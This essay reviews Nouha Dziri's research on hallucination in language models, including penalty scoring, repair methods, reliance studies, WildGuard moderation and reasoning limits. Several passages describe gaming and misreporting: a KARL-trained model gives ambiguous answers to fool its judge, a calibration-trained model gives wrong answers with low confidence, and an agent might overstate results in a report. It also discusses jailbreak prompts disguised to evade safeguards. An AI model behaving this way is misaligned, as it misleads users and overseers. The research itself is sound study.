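More recently, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

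Their proof turns a language model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Show the classifier an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and have it accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err_c is the share it gets wrong, the rate at which the model itself generates errors satisfies

err ≥ 2·err_c − |V|/|E| − δ.

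Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training distribution gives them. The reasoning is that an error can pass as valid only if the model gives it substantial probability, so the model will sometimes generate it. If a calibrated model instead gives valid statements too little probability, it must have put the missing probability elsewhere, mostly on errors. Someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny and barely weakens the bound.

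For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the bound is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always says "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would be badly calibrated, so the result does not show that hallucination is inevitable after further training.

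Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination on benchmarks. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. They proposed telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, so that it should answer only if its confidence is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain.

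Dziri suspected that models had picked up bad habits from internet text, but this argument does not depend on bad text. It also gives exposure bias a smaller role, because it applies regardless of how a model is fitted to its data, including to models that don't predict one word at a time. But the argument about rare facts explains little about the errors Dziri counted. A WoW snippet contains the facts the model needs, and GPT-2 did not invent its fifteen years of photography because it lacked knowledge of cinematography. The point about benchmarks is closer to her work, since it matches BEGIN's finding that metrics rank admissions of ignorance below inventions.

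Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive on four leading models of late 2025 in a *Nature* follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked each model 4,326 factual questions and tried a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the remedy lowered every model's score, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would reject it. When errors carried a 1-point penalty, stated in the prompt, the remedy raised every model's score.

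| | Accuracy only: without → with remedy | Announced 1-point penalty: without → with remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The remedy also helped when the model wasn't told about the penalty, so the penalty itself reverses the incentive. Announcing the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 even without the remedy, which suggests that the model can decline to answer when told about the penalty. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, however, all four models scored below zero without the remedy and would have done better by never answering.

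The experiment shows that accuracy scoring discourages a useful fix, but not how much hallucination such scoring has caused, because nobody trained a model under each rule and compared the results. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the related objection that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but does not separate them empirically.

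### Correcting names after the fact

Dziri's earliest remedy leaves the model alone and edits its output. Neural Path Hunter, the subject of the 2021 paper, needs a knowledge graph whose facts are triples such as (*The BFG*, written by, Roald Dahl). It works in four steps:

1. A dialogue model writes a reply.
2. A critic marks the names in the reply that look wrong, and the system masks them.
3. A language model reads the conversation and the masked reply and builds a query for each gap, taking account of the names already filled in.
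4. The system scores the triples within a few links of the conversation's topic and inserts the name from the best match.

In one conversation about Roald Dahl, GPT-2's response listed *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man* among his other books. Neural Path Hunter replaced these titles with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

To train the critic, Dziri and colleagues corrupted human replies, either by replacing a name with another of the same type from outside the local graph or by swapping subject and object ("Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo"). On 500 replies labelled by people, 83% of what the critic flagged was hallucinated, but it found only 61% of the hallucinations.

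The paper reports relative improvements of 20.35% on FeQA, an automatic measure of faithfulness based on question answering, and 39.98% in human evaluation. Both figures appear to be averages over three dialogue models. The FeQA gain was 34% for the weakest model but only 9% for the strongest (from 26.5 to 29.0). In the human evaluation, raters saw 200 replies per model that the critic had flagged. The share of these replies containing hallucinations fell from 95.5–97.5% to 56.5–59%, so the repair failed in most cases. Fluency dropped by 3 to 5.5 points.

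The method can correct only names, so it cannot remove an invented opinion or an invented career in photography. It also needs a graph that contains the right answer.

### Subtracting a model that hallucinates

Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, changed the model's parameters directly. They fine-tuned a model on dialogue to get parameters θ₀, then trained a copy further on hallucinated replies to get an "anti-expert", θ₁. The difference τ = θ₁ − θ₀ is a record of what the copy changed in learning to hallucinate. Earlier work had subtracted a fixed multiple of τ from every parameter. Elastic Weight Removal (EWR) adjusts each parameter according to its importance:

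θ′ = (λ₀f₀θ₀ − λ₁f₁τ) / (λ₀f₀ + λ₁f₁)

The importance f₀ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the ordinary dialogue data, which approximates the Fisher information. It is large when a small change in the parameter would greatly alter the model's predictions. The team computed f₁ in the same way on the hallucinated data. The constants λ₀ and λ₁ set the overall strength.

The formula simplifies to θ′ = θ₀ − wθ₁, where w = λ₁f₁/(λ₀f₀ + λ₁f₁). Parameters that matter mainly for ordinary dialogue have a small w and barely change. If θ₀ is 0.50, θ₁ is 0.60 and w is 0.1, the new value is 0.44, whereas subtracting a tenth of τ would give 0.49. Most of the change therefore comes from shrinking the parameter towards zero, not from moving it away from the anti-expert.

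Three annotators judged replies from Flan-T5, a model already trained to follow instructions, after it was fine-tuned on WoW. They rated cooperativeness from 1 to 3 and paraphrasing from 1 to 2.

| | Faithful | Cooperative | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 72.3% | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| With CTRL's tokens | 85.5% | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| With CTRL's tokens and EWR | 96.8% | 1.50 | 1.08 |

The model in the last row was faithful at an impressive rate, partly because it copied more and responded less to the other speaker. To counter this, Daheim and colleagues added a second model, trained on replies that reworded their source. This version, which did not use CTRL's tokens, paraphrased more than plain Flan-T5 (1.25) but was faithful only 75.1% of the time, a gain too small to be statistically significant.

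Without any remedy (first row), Flan-T5 was unfaithful in about 28% of its replies after training on WoW, where most of the human replies were hallucinated. The figure for GPT-2 in the 2022 experiment was 81.2%. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because the annotators and decoding method differed, but the gap is very large and suggests that amplification was specific to particular models and set-ups.

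### Rewarding each sentence

Neither of these methods uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became a standard way to train chatbots. In RLHF, people compare whole answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to earn a high reward. A single score for a long answer does not reveal which sentence was wrong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, a paper Dziri co-wrote, therefore had annotators mark the errors themselves. They trained one reward model for irrelevant or repetitive phrases, one for sentences that the source passages did not support, and one for missing information in the whole answer. The reward at each token t is

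r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_kj) · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β log [P(a_t | s_t) / P₀(a_t | s_t)].

R_k(x, y, j) is the score that reward model k gives to segment j of answer y to question x. The indicator 1(t = T_kj) applies that score only at the segment's last token, and w_k is the weight on that type of error. The final term penalizes the model for diverging from the initial model P₀, where a_t is the token chosen and s_t is the text before it. The factuality model scores each sentence +1 or −1 and has a weight of 0.5, so an unsupported sentence reduces the reward by 0.5 at its last token, even if the next sentence is correct.

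The team tested the method on T5-large, using questions that came with source passages. The factuality model detected no error in 74.9% of sentences before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after ordinary RLHF and 81.6% after the fine-grained version. The last score may be inflated because the fine-grained version was trained against the same factuality model, but human annotators also found fewer factual errors in its answers. In 200 comparisons of overall quality, people preferred the fine-grained version in 30.5% and ordinary RLHF in 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

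The rewards also conflicted. When Wu and colleagues halved the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the factuality score rose from 76.0% to 86.0%, but answers grew from about 75 to 110 tokens because the model drew on more of the passages. The factuality model, which was about 78% accurate, often misjudged sentences that heavily reworded the source. BEGIN had found the same fault in the metrics it tested, but here the misjudgments also affected training.

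### Training for factuality now

Current methods often reward a model for abstaining when it lacks the knowledge to answer, which has exposed new ways to game the reward. *KARL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to encourage this kind of abstention. When a single language model judged whether each answer was correct, incorrect or an abstention, the trained model learned to give ambiguous answers that could pass as correct if they happened to contain the right answer and as abstentions if they did not. *KARL* addressed this by using text matching to detect phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the remaining answers to the judge.

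*Features as Rewards* (2026) trains a model to maintain, correct or retract its own claims when a probe flags them as possible hallucinations. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The method resembles Neural Path Hunter's critic and repair, but it is not limited to names and can retract a claim that has no good replacement.

Other work asks the model to state its confidence and rewards it for being well calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that rewarding calibration alone can make a model less accurate. In one comparison, a model started with 9.3% of its answers correct and an average calibration error of 0.51. Training on log loss, a standard calibration reward, cut the error to 0.005, but accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give wrong answers and report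 almost no confidence in them. A variant called Log-1, which seems to add credit for correct answers, raised accuracy to 18.1% and reduced calibration error to 0.15.

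## From hallucination to the trustworthiness and safety of deployed models

In the introduction to her 2023 thesis, Dziri argues that hallucinations become a safety problem when people believe them and act on them. Fluent text sounds convincingly human, she argues, so users may trust information that a chatbot has made up. She notes that organisations already use chatbots in healthcare, education and banking. She also warns that malicious groups could use them for large-scale disinformation, and that marginalized communities would suffer most. The experiments in the thesis do not test whether users believe hallucinations, but she later co-wrote a study of when people rely on a model.

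### How expressed confidence affects reliance

*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) had people play a trivia game with an AI agent. Players saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later and score zero. The agent's opening words were phrases that nine deployed models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, had often produced. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

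In one experiment, every participant worked through the same 30 geography questions with two agents. One agent used only confident and moderately confident phrases, and the other used only moderately confident and unsure ones. The table shows how often people relied on each kind of phrase.

| Phrase | Usually confident agent | Usually unsure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confident ("I'm certain it's") | 95.2% | not used |
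| Moderate ("I'm pretty sure it's") | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Unsure ("It could be") | not used | 9.6% |

People relied less on a moderate phrase when it came from the usually confident agent (49% versus 54%, according to the paper's text), presumably because it sounded like a warning by comparison. A developer could therefore match each phrase to the model's real accuracy and still mislead some users, because people interpret the same phrase differently when it comes from different models.

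People also relied on moderate phrases more often for college mathematics (58.5% of the time) than for law (49.6%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation, although the language models of the time often were not.

The third experiment added greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to half of one agent's replies. The greetings raised the agent's perceived warmth by 33% on average but reliance on it by only 1.7%. The abstract also reports that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. That figure is a correlation, found by grouping participants by how they rated the agent, and deciding to rely on the agent may have led people to rate it more highly.

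These results support Dziri's view that a chatbot should admit when it doesn't know. Her thesis shows that models can be trained to do this. On 200 questions that the snippet did not answer, the best model trained on FaithDial responded appropriately 83.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW) with loss truncation. *Rel-A.I.* shows that people respond to expressions of uncertainty, since they relied on unsure phrases less than a tenth of the time. But only 39.8% of participants wanted to work with the unsure agent again, compared with 74% for the confident one. A company that wants users to return therefore has a reason to prefer the confident agent, much as accuracy benchmarks give developers a reason to prefer models that guess.

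However, the answers were hidden, so nobody in the game read a hallucination. The experiments show that people respond to expressed confidence, but they don't measure how often people believe a detailed falsehood that they could compare with what they already know. Participants' pay also didn't depend on their scores, so mistakes had no consequences for them outside the game.

The link between hallucination and disinformation is weaker. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, treats hallucinations as a distinct kind of misinformation because the systems that produce them have no intent to deceive. A propagandist, however, wants a tool that will repeat a falsehood he has already chosen. Dziri's definition counts a reply that restates an invented news report as faithful to that report, so a more faithful model might serve the propagandist better. Deliberate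 falsehoods therefore call for safeguards beyond reducing hallucination, which protects people from accidental ones.

### Faithfulness is only part of trustworthiness

In the thesis's final chapter, Dziri treats faithfulness as one of several requirements for a trustworthy system, which should also take account of different social and cultural norms, reason logically, and explain its decisions. She doubts that larger language models trained only to predict text will meet these requirements. She points out that people do not become good programmers just by looking at a thousand lines of code, since they also learn from tutorials, classes and books. She proposes talking about "knowledge models" instead of language models. These would justify their answers and keep track of how facts change, but she does not specify how to build one.

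In one of her examples, GPT-2 was asked who is president of the United States and answered "Donald Trump", which was correct from 2017 until 2021 but out of date when she wrote. The answer became correct again in January 2025, although GPT-2 had not changed. An answer without a source or date can be right by luck, and the user has no way to tell.

In another of Dziri's examples, someone asked GPT-3 whether an overdose was harmful. It correctly replied that a large overdose can stop a person's breathing and kill them without treatment, but it also called people who overdose "criminals". Dziri uses the example to show that a medically accurate reply can still be unethical.

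The example does not quite separate safety from faithfulness, though. "Criminals" is a claim that a medical snippet would not support, so an annotator following Dziri's definition would mark the reply as partly hallucinated. A clearer case is a snippet that insults people who overdose, because a reply restating it would be faithful and still demeaning. Dangerous instructions copied accurately from a manual would also be both faithful and true. A faithfulness score alone therefore cannot establish that a system is safe. Some hallucinations do little harm, as when a chatbot invents a favourite Harry Potter film.

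Dziri similarly argues that no single metric captures everything, so researchers should use measures of faithfulness, safety, relevance and human-like conversation together, and document where their evaluations fail. The scores are best kept separate, because an average could hide trade-offs like the one in CTRL, which became more faithful by copying the snippet without responding to the other speaker.

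She also wants researchers to maintain datasets the way programmers maintain open-source software, so that anyone can propose a correction. She bases this idea on FaithDial, which repaired an existing dataset instead of building a new one. The approach would work well for facts that go out of date, but each correction makes new results harder to compare with old ones unless researchers record which version they used.

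### Detecting harm and refusals

At Ai2, Dziri began working directly on safety. Her website, whose latest news item dates from October 2024, says she co-leads safety and post-training for OLMo, the institute's open language model. She was the last author of *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which presents a moderation model that detects harmful user prompts, harmful replies from language models, and refusals.

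The third question matters because a harmless reply may still be unhelpful. If a programmer asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning stop a running program, the correct command and a lecture about violence are both harmless. Only a refusal label shows that the lecture didn't answer the question. BEGIN had given generic replies their own class for a similar reason.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 86,759 examples, most of them synthetic, covering 13 kinds of risk in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. They then tested it on 1,725 exchanges, each labelled by three annotators. The table gives F1 scores.

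| Task | WildGuard | GPT-4 | Best other open tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 88.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 |
| Harmful replies | 75.4 | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Refusals | 88.6 | 92.4 | 73.1 |

WildGuard's clearest advance over other open tools was in detecting refusals. Every system had trouble identifying harmful replies, and so did people. Annotators' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.50 for harmful replies, compared with 0.72 for refusals. In Dziri's WoW audit, linguists sorted replies into five classes by how well the snippet supported them, and their kappa was 0.89. The tasks and annotators differed, but it makes sense that people agree more readily about whether a text supports a statement than about whether the statement is harmful.

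Rao and colleagues also used WildGuard as a filter around Tulu 2, an open chatbot from Ai2. On 2,000 harmful prompts designed to get past safety training, the share that succeeded fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. Refusals of 250 harmless prompts in a similar style rose from none to one (0.4%). This is direct evidence that a filter can make a chatbot safer, at least against the kinds of prompt tested.

But WildGuard has no label for whether a reply is true or whether a source supports it. If a student asks a harmless history question and the chatbot invents a date, none of WildGuard's labels would identify the error. The tool covers some falsehoods because misinformation is one of its four risk groups, but a developer who wanted to catch ordinary hallucinations would need a separate faithfulness judge.

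### From "cannot reason" to uneven reasoning

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They argued that the models matched familiar patterns instead of learning general procedures. GPT-4 got 59% of 3-digit by 3-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell towards zero as problems grew. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problem sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. It tended to succeed when the partial calculations a problem needed had appeared often in its training data. The team also argued that errors compound. If a model gets each of n independent steps right with probability 1 − ε, it gets them all right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a model with a 1% error rate per step has a 37% chance of completing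 100 steps without error. On 4-digit by 2-digit multiplication, 82.3% of correct answers came with working that contained at least one error, so these answers, like the reply about the River Severn, were true but did not follow from what was supposed to support them.

Her thesis, from the same year, goes further and says that current language models on their own "cannot do basic reasoning". That claim no longer holds. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest sets new problems every year and requires full proofs, which a model could hardly produce by matching familiar calculations. The argument about compounding errors also assumes that a model seldom recovers from a wrong step, which is less true of systems that can check and revise their work. Dziri and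 her colleagues had recommended methods of refining answers.

By 2026 Dziri's position was more moderate. In a keynote that April, she described the abilities of current models as "jagged" because they could solve Olympiad-style problems yet fail at arithmetic with large numbers when they had no tools. This account comes from an attendee's notes in *Towards Trustworthy LLMs* (Bochman, 2026), so the wording may be Bochman's.

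Bochman places her at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. But the line giving that affiliation also appears at the top of *The Changing Shape of AI Systems*, his notes on another speaker's talk, so it is weak evidence that she had moved. The last dated listing of her at Ai2 is for a panel on 2 December 2025, in Huang's conference tutorial *Science of Trustworthy Generative Foundation Models* (2025).

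### Rewarding partial progress

The keynote also proposed a way to teach models unfamiliar skills. In reinforcement learning, a model usually gets a reward only if its final answer is correct. A long solution that is 80% right but ends in a wrong answer gets nothing, while a lucky answer reached by bad reasoning gets the full reward. Dziri argued for dense rewards, which give credit for intermediate steps. The fine-grained feedback she had worked on in 2023 similarly gave credit for individual sentences in an answer.

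Partial credit matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. The model makes several attempts at a task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four attempts all score 0, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. If partial credit gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.45 and training reinforces the last attempt.

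Her team tested the idea on Delta, a dataset of tasks unlikely to have appeared in training data, including a puzzle about factories that sort robots and a simulation of bouncing balls. According to Bochman, nearly every attempt earned zero under pass/fail rewards, and the models failed to learn. With dense rewards, performance rose from zero to around 80%. The team then switched back to pass/fail rewards, and the model eventually reached full solutions in what she called a "grokking moment", a late jump from partial to general success.

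In 2026 Dziri concluded that reinforcement learning can teach models new skills if the rewards, data and difficulty are right. This is a notable change from *Faith and Fate*. In 2023 her team spent $90,000 on two runs training GPT-3 long past the point where its accuracy levelled off, and saw no grokking on multiplication.

Dense rewards are easiest to apply where a computer can check each step, as with code, where developers can run a separate test on each function. A conversation has no such test, so developers need a model to judge each sentence. The model used for this in the 2023 work often marked down supported sentences that reworded their source. Success on Delta therefore does not show that dense rewards would make a chatbot more faithful.

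### Does one weakness explain the failures?

In two talks in 2025, Dziri argued that neither larger models nor better data would be enough. In her abstract for the International Symposium on Trustworthy Foundation Models, she describes reasoning models as brittle and warns that unpredictable failures matter more as people use them in high-stakes settings. She also warns of growing reliance on outputs "even when wrong" and a loss of independent thinking. In *Building Trustworthy LLMs*, a talk at an ICML workshop, she called high-quality data fundamental to safety but insufficient. Her own results already supported this view, since the best model trained on FaithDial hallucinated far more often than the people who had edited the dataset.

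The 2026 keynote attributed both calculation errors and safety failures to models' poor generalization beyond their training data. On this account, a model fails at an unfamiliar calculation, or refuses a harmful request in its usual wording but complies when the wording is unfamiliar, largely because it has learned to recognise a pattern without grasping the principle.

*WildGuard* provides some support for the safety half of this claim. Llama-Guard2, a moderation model from Meta, had an F1 score of 85.6 on plainly worded prompts but only 46.1 on prompts disguised to get past safeguards. WildGuard, which was trained on both kinds, scored 91.7 and 85.5. Its score on disguised prompts fell to 77.1 when the team removed synthetic examples of them from the training data, so training on those examples clearly helped. But some of the gap between the two kinds of prompt may arise because disguised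 prompts are harder for anyone to classify, and moderation is a different task from deciding how to respond, as a chatbot must.

Poor generalization explains hallucination less well. After training on conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW), GPT-2 hallucinated in most of its replies to other conversations from the same dataset. The test conversations were not especially novel, and the model had learned much of the behaviour from its training data, which poor generalization does not explain. Novelty mattered more once the data were clean. A model trained on FaithDial hallucinated much more often on TopicalChat than on FaithDial's own test set, so poor generalization can limit how far faithful behaviour carries over to new data.

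Better reasoning has not removed the problem either. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, leading models of late 2025 still guessed wrong often enough to score below zero when errors carried heavy penalties. In her symposium abstract, Dziri warns that agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, make such risks worse. For example, an agent might run an experiment and overstate the results in its report. In Dziri's terms, the report would be unfaithful to its source, the results, and someone who read only the report would have no way to notice.

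Dziri has yet to show that reducing hallucination makes a deployed system safer overall. Her experiments measured faithfulness, reliance and harmful replies separately, in different systems. To test this directly, researchers could give people a real task, such as choosing between insurance policies, and assign them either a more faithful or a less faithful version of the same chatbot. They could then compare people's decisions and how often each version gave harmful replies or refused reasonable requests.
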